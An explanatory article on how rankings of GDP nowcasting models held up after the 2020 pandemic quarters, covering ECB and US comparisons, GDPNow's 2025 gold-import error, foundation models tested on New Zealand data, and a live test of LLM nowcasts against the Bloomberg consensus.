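Suppose two forecasts have RMSEs of 1.0 and 1.1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best weight on the first is then 0.73, which gives the combined forecast an MSE of 0.968, compared with 0.993 for equal weights. But the forecaster has to estimate the weight from past errors, which adds roughly 0.968/n to the MSE after n quarters. The estimated weight therefore needs about 40 quarters of past errors to match equal weights, and more if the models' relative accuracy changes in the meantime.

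A few pandemic quarters can also dominate estimated weights. If each model's weight is inversely proportional to its MSE, model A in the invented example gets 61% in the calm sample and 29% once the two pandemic quarters are included, while equal weighting gives it 50% in both cases.

One absurd forecast can distort an equally weighted average, but not a median. If one of ten models is wrong by 30 points, as the AR(2) was for euro area GDP in 2020Q3, it moves the average by 3 points.

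### Testing models on simulated breaks

Because there have been few real crises, forecasters can use simulated ones to compare models. They generate artificial data with a known type of break, run every model on the data and compare the errors. They can vary the size, timing and duration of the shock, and can simulate thousands of cases so that chance has little effect on the comparison.

The ranking then depends on the shocks the forecaster chose. Take the earlier bridge equation, ŷ = 0.4 + 0.3x̄, and the U-MIDAS regression, ŷ = 0.4 + 0.15x₁ + 0.10x₂ + 0.05x₃. Suppose output falls by 3% in one month and then grows normally from the lower level. The survey is −6 in that month and zero in all others.

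| Month of the fall | GDP growth (%) | Bridge nowcast (%) | U-MIDAS nowcast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2.6 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Third | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

U-MIDAS is more accurate when output falls in the first month of the quarter, and the bridge equation is more accurate when it falls in the third. If the forecaster simulates only third-month shocks, like that of March 2020, the bridge equation will be more accurate every time, and a thousand repetitions will make the result look certain even though it depends on the timing of the shock.

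Simulations are more useful for finding weaknesses in models than for choosing the best one. They can show that an autoregression becomes explosive after one extreme quarter, or that a random forest can't predict a record fall. To rank models overall from such results, the forecaster has to assume how likely each kind of shock is, and past data contain too few crises to estimate these probabilities.

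## Which rankings held after 2021

So far, neither the rankings from before 2020 nor those that include the pandemic quarters have been a reliable guide to which models have performed best since 2022. The European Central Bank's newest models have been more accurate than their predecessors since 2022, although they were less accurate before the pandemic. In New Zealand, a standard time-series model was more accurate than a very simple rule before and during the pandemic, but less accurate afterwards. But the samples since 2022 are short and contain no shock on the scale of 2020.

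### The ECB's old and new models

The models that the ECB had used since 2015 were reasonably accurate until late 2019 and then deteriorated. Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz (2025), in *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world*, describe the system that replaced them:

| | Old models | New models |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the GDP equations | Industrial production and services output, or surveys of purchasing managers | Value added in industry, services and construction |
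| Models that predict the inputs | Three VARs and two factor models | Three VARs and three factor models |
| Data in those models | Monthly | Monthly and quarterly |
| Typical size of shocks | Constant | Changes over time |
| Point forecast | Mean | Median |

The new system works in two steps. For each of the three sectors, a dynamic factor model and a mixed-frequency VAR predict value added, which is the sector's output minus the goods and services it buys from other firms. The factor models' predictions then go into one bridge equation for GDP, and the VARs' predictions go into another:

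yₜ = α + β₁(industry)ₜ + β₂(services)ₜ + β₃(construction)ₜ + εₜ

Each equation produces a probability distribution for GDP growth. The ECB pools the two distributions and takes the median. The three sectors produce nearly all of GDP, so the equation relating them to GDP is close to an accounting identity, and most of the nowcast error probably comes from the sector predictions.

The ECB stopped using surveys directly in its GDP equations because their relation to output had become weaker and less stable, though it still uses them to predict the sectors. It also added data on services production, because the lack of such data had contributed to the old models' decline.

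The test covers the 14 quarters from 2022Q1 to 2025Q2. Each system produced 12 estimates per quarter, one every two weeks, from about five months before the quarter ended to two weeks afterwards. The target was the first official GDP figure. Eraslan and colleagues used real data vintages where they existed and simulated the publication delays for the other series.

The old models predicted growth that was too low on average, while the new ones had almost no bias and a smaller mean absolute error overall. However, the new models' errors did not shrink steadily as data came in. According to a footnote, the old models had been more accurate before the pandemic. If both systems had existed in 2021, a forecaster who relied on pre-pandemic accuracy would have chosen the one that did worse over the next three and a half years.

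The new models also had better forecast ranges at every date. The measure here is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If X and X′ are two independent draws from the predicted distribution and y is actual growth, then

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

where E stands for the average over all draws. Lower is better, and for a forecast without any range the score is just the absolute error. Suppose two forecasts both miss by 0.2 point. If the first has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 point, its score is 0.12. If the second has a standard deviation of 1 point, its score is 0.25, because its range is far too wide. A model with constant volatility that has 2020 in its estimation sample is likely to have this problem.

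The comparison probably favors the new models. Eraslan and colleagues say that the redesign particularly emphasized accuracy after the pandemic, so ECB staff knew many of the test quarters when they chose the data and the equations, whereas the old models were designed before those quarters. The new models did well in 2025Q3, the first quarter after the test. Their estimates stayed between just under 0.2% and 0.3%, and the official figure fell within their 50% range.

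The ECB's published staff projections, which add expert judgement to the models, were more accurate overall than the new models. This comparison uses far fewer forecasts, because staff finish a projection only once a quarter, around the middle of the second month. Still, the result is consistent with 2020, when professional forecasters could use information the models lacked.

### How much 14 quarters can show

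The 12 estimates for each quarter share one outcome, so the 168 estimates in the ECB's test contain little more evidence about the models' general accuracy than 14 would. A rough test of two models can count how often each came closer, treating the quarters as independent. If the models are equally good, one of them will be closer in at least 11 of the 14 quarters about 5.7% of the time, and in at least 12 about 1.3% of the time. A model therefore has to be closer in at least 12 quarters for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. A model that is better in 65% of quarters in the long run would manage this only about 8% of the time.

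A test that uses the size of the errors can do better than this, but it is still limited to the kinds of shock in the sample. The 14 quarters include the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the trade tensions of 2025. They are good evidence about turbulent years when euro area GDP moved little, but they provide no evidence about a collapse in GDP.

### A forest that improved late in the quarter

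Eraslan and colleagues also tested a quantile regression forest. An ordinary random forest averages the growth rates in each group of past quarters. The quantile version keeps all of them, so it can also predict percentiles, such as the rate that GDP growth has a 10% chance of falling below. The ECB's version has 1,000 trees. Each final group holds at least ten observations, and each split considers a third of the indicators.

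The forest had larger errors than the new bridge equations early on, but smaller ones towards the end of the quarter being predicted. Its advantage was greatest in 2022, when economies were still reopening and energy prices were rising sharply. Over a longer sample starting in 2017, it was slightly less accurate than the new models. Eraslan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the forest's good results are specific to volatile years.

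The pattern within the quarter is the reverse of the one in the Dutch test, where the random forest led early and the factor model overtook it later. A forecaster who followed the Dutch results would therefore have used the ECB's forest at the wrong time. The difference may be partly because the ECB's forest fills in missing months from each indicator's own past, so its early nowcasts contain little information about the current quarter.

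### A US ranking that ends in 2021

The largest comparison for the United States ends too early to test either guide. Karagiannakis (2025), in *Real-Time GDP Nowcasting in a Data-Rich Mixed-Frequency Environment*, ranked 85 combinations of models and data treatments using 171 monthly and 87 quarterly indicators. Despite the title, the test is in pseudo-real time. It covers 2003Q1 to 2021Q1, with a rolling estimation window of about 33 years. A companion website, *The Big Macro Nowcasting Ranking*, is meant to add new models continuously, but its scores also end in March 2021.

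The ranking does show how much the order can depend on a few extreme quarters. The table gives errors relative to an AR(1) for nowcasts made at the end of the quarter, for some of the models:

| Model | Relative RMSE | Relative MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted linear regressions on factors | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Factor model, one factor from selected indicators | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Bayesian VAR with changing volatility | 0.65 | 0.76 |
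| Averaged linear regressions, separate months | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Constant growth | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Sparse-group lasso with MIDAS | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| LSTM | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The constant-growth forecast is the mean growth rate over the estimation window. The boosted regressions are 19% more accurate than this forecast by RMSE, but only 10% more accurate by MAE. The AR(1) has an RMSE of 2.08 points of quarterly growth and an MAE of 0.74. Its RMSE is 2.8 times its MAE, compared with about 1.25 times for normally distributed errors, so a few quarters must have produced most of the squared error, mainly those of the 2020 collapse and rebound.

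The choice between RMSE and MAE affects rank much more when Karagiannakis makes nowcasts every month and averages the scores over the current quarter and the next four. Constant growth ranks 47th of the 85 models by RMSE but 10th by MAE. Random forests also rank much higher by MAE, which he thinks may be because a few isolated errors raise their RMSE. But these ranks exaggerate small differences. On the website, the average relative RMSE is 0.925 for the top model and 0.947 for constant growth. The scores are close because hardly any model can predict growth more than two quarters ahead.

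The results also conflict with earlier tests. In the test by Babii and colleagues, which ended in 2017, the sparse-group lasso was much more accurate than the New York Fed's model early in the quarter. The LSTM had the lowest average error in Hopp's test of 2016 to 2021. In this comparison, both did slightly worse than a constant-growth forecast. Karagiannakis suggests that a few selected indicators may not be enough to predict GDP. For the LSTM, differences in design could matter just as much, since the version in the table used quarterly averages and Hopp's used monthly data.

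### Gold imports and GDPNow in early 2025

GDPNow has published real-time estimates for every quarter since the pandemic, and its errors vary widely. Its final estimate was 0.1 percentage point from the advance figure in 2026Q3, but 2.4 points off in 2025Q1 because of a problem unrelated to a recession.

In early 2025, traders shipped large amounts of gold to the United States because they feared new tariffs on it. These shipments count as imports in the monthly trade figures, but the BEA leaves most of them out of GDP because investors store the gold instead of consuming it or using it in production. GDPNow predicted the imports in GDP from the monthly trade figures, which works well as long as gold is a small and stable part of trade.

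An invented example shows how a small category can cause a large error. Suppose goods imports are worth 11% of GDP and gold is normally 1% of those imports. If gold imports rise to six times their usual level and nothing else changes, total goods imports rise by 5%. A model that treats the increase as ordinary imports subtracts 0.55 point from quarterly growth, or about 2.2 points at an annual rate, when it should subtract nothing.

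On 28 February 2025, after the trade figures for January came out, GDPNow's estimate for first-quarter growth fell from 2.3% to −1.5%. The Atlanta Fed soon began publishing a second estimate that excluded gold. It left the standard version unchanged, in line with its rule that the code stays fixed until the advance estimate is out. The final estimates were −2.7% for the standard version and −1.5% for the adjusted one, and the BEA's advance figure was −0.3%. Excluding gold halved the error, from 2.4 percentage points to 1.2.

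Forecasters could not have learned from rankings based on past recessions or on 2020 that the relation between two trade series would break down while the rest of the economy behaved fairly normally. A model that adds up the components of GDP is especially exposed to such a break because it subtracts whatever imports it predicts, while a factor model can treat one odd series as noise. The same component method had given GDPNow a far better final nowcast than the New York Fed's factor model in 2020Q2, but it did not protect GDPNow in the later break.

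### Pre-trained forecasting models in New Zealand

Some newer models, called time-series foundation models, need no estimation on GDP data. They learn general patterns from huge collections of series, such as electricity use, retail sales and web traffic, and then forecast a new series from its past values. In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) tested three families (Amazon's Chronos, Nixtla's TimeGPT and Salesforce's Moirai) on New Zealand data. The models forecast annual growth in GDP and in three broad sectors one quarter ahead, using past growth alone and no monthly indicators.

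There were two simple competitors. Persistence predicts that the latest growth rate will continue. ARIMA is a standard model that uses past values, changes and errors of the series, with coefficients estimated on an expanding window. The table gives the average rank by RMSE across the four series, for five of the nine models:

| Model | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023Q1–2024Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai, medium size | 1.75 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
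| ARIMA | 4.25 | 6.5 | 7.75 |
| Chronos, small | 6 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Persistence | 7.25 | 9 | 4.25 |
| TimeGPT | 7.75 | 7.25 | 8.75 |

Persistence ranked last for every series in 2020–2022, as expected of a rule that always repeats the previous quarter. From 2023 it ranked well ahead of ARIMA, which had been better in both earlier periods. A forecaster who relied on either earlier period's ranking would therefore have chosen the worse of the two. For goods-producing industries, ARIMA's mean absolute error after 2022 was 4.7 points, compared with 1.7 for persistence. The pandemic's swings had probably distorted ARIMA's coefficients, whereas persistence has none. However, the period after 2022 covers only seven quarters.

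Moirai did well in all three periods, so its ranking would be the only one that held. But some of its results are suspiciously good. For quarterly GDP growth, its RMSE was 0.27 point, compared with 0.49 for the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's boosted trees and 0.63 for its factor model, both of which use hundreds of indicators. In other tests, past GDP alone has rarely predicted growth that well. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the New Zealand series may have been in the models' training data, in which case Moirai could have learned the outcomes it was supposed to predict. They also warn that it is unfair to compare a model that uses the latest data with one that used older vintages.

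Moirai's small errors in 2020–2022 can be partly explained without assuming that it saw these data in training. Annual growth in 2021Q2 compares output with a lockdown quarter, so a model that captures this pattern can forecast the very high growth that a persistence forecast would miss. But GDP data up to early 2020 gave no indication of how far output was about to fall.

### Why text about 2020 spoils a test on 2020

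The same problem is worse for large language models, because their training data contain thousands of articles reporting that US GDP fell at an annual rate of about a third in 2020Q2 and then rebounded. Asking such a model in 2026 to nowcast that quarter tests its recall of those articles as well as its ability to forecast.

To keep later data out of an ordinary model, the forecaster ends the estimation sample before the quarter in question and estimates the coefficients again. Doing the same with a language model would be expensive, because it would have to be retrained on older text. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date only partly suppressed its knowledge of later facts.

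Removing the GDP figures from the training text would not solve the problem either. The remaining text would still include information that a forecaster in April 2020 did not have, such as that lockdowns lasted weeks rather than years, that services fell more than industry, and that share prices recovered quickly. The same objection applies to any quarter before a model's training data end, which for models released in 2025 includes most of the quarters since 2022. The only way to avoid it is to test models live, storing their predictions before the official figure exists.

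### A live test of four language models

Zhao and colleagues gave four language models access to web search and asked them for hourly nowcasts of 16 US indicators, including GDP, inflation, payrolls and retail sales. The main test covers official releases from December 2025 to early May 2026. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. All three developers have since released newer models, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what language models can do.

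The benchmark is the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists. To combine 16 indicators in one score, Zhao and colleagues weighted them by their effect on share prices:

1. For releases from January 2010 to October 2025, they measured the surprise, which is the official figure minus the consensus, divided by the usual size of surprises in that indicator.
2. They regressed the movement in US share price futures, from five minutes before each release to 30 minutes after it, on these surprises. The coefficients are the weights.
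3. In the live test, they treated the gap between a model's last nowcast and the consensus as a predicted surprise, and multiplied it by the weight to get a predicted share price movement.
4. They compared the squared errors of these predictions with those of the consensus, which always predicts a surprise of zero.

The score is

(S_c − S_m) / (S_c + S_m)

where S_m is the model's total squared error and S_c is that of the consensus. Zero means equal accuracy, and positive scores favour the model. These are the scores with the original weights and with weights estimated without March to December 2020:

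| Model | All releases in the weights | Without 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3, larger | −0.028 | −0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | −0.025 |
| ARIMA | −0.118 | −0.112 |
| Qwen3, smaller | −0.122 | −0.110 |

GPT-5's squared error was 0.8% lower than the consensus's, a statistical tie, while the smaller Qwen3 model's was 28% higher. GPT-5 lost its lead to the larger Qwen3 model when Zhao and colleagues used each model's median nowcast from the day before the release.

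Dropping 2020 changed little because the excluded releases are only 120 of 2,163 and the regression already limited their influence. It uses the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly for large ones. With a threshold of 1, an error of 10 adds 9.5 to the loss, compared with 50 under half the squared error. The two largest weights, on consumer prices and the ISM manufacturing survey, changed by less than 3%. This check covers only the scoring weights, so it can't show how the language models would have performed in 2020.

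GDP makes up 8% of the score by weight, and the releases cover only two quarters. Three of the four models were slightly better than the consensus on GDP, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was worse. The consensus was accurate from the start by relative squared error, and no model was materially better.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated hourly one-dollar bets on the range containing each model's nowcast, using prices from the prediction market Polymarket. For 2026Q1 GDP, bets based on all four language models made money, and three of the models earned more than GDPNow, but the New York Fed's nowcast earned the most. During one stretch, 110 of the bets based on the New York Fed's nowcast were on growth of 2.0 to 2.5%, at an average price of 11 cents per dollar of payout. The advance figure was 2.0%, the bottom of that range. If it had been 1.9%, all 110 bets would have lost, although the nowcast would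 have been almost equally accurate. The simulation included more than a thousand hourly bets, but they all depended on the same GDP figure and so tested the models on only one quarter.

Zhao and colleagues found no sign that the language models had copied published forecasts, although the models could have found these online. The models' last nowcasts typically differed from the consensus by 0.42 of a normal surprise, and the gap did not close as the release approached. Their GDP nowcasts were even further from GDPNow and the New York Fed's nowcast.

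A follow-up in July and August 2026 tested different ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the original instructions it scored −0.080, well below its earlier −0.029. A team of agents, in which one researched and another checked the result, scored 0.020. The team made more cautious predictions. If r is the actual share price movement and q the predicted one, the prediction beats the consensus only when

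(r − q)² < r²

This requires q to have the same sign as r and to be less than twice as large. The single agent's predicted surprises averaged 0.97 of the normal size, while the actual surprises averaged 0.62, and it got the direction right only 38% of the time. The team's predicted surprises averaged 0.26 of the normal size, and it got the direction right 54% of the time.

Like older methods, the language models all stayed too close to the recent trend when a monthly series reversed sharply. In March 2026 they predicted that retail sales would rise by 0.4 to 0.6%, but sales rose by 1.7%. They also all predicted growth in industrial production in a month when it fell. The test period had no recession, but these errors resemble those of the autoregressions in 2020Q3, and they give reason to doubt that models that tied with the consensus in calm months would also do so in a sudden collapse.
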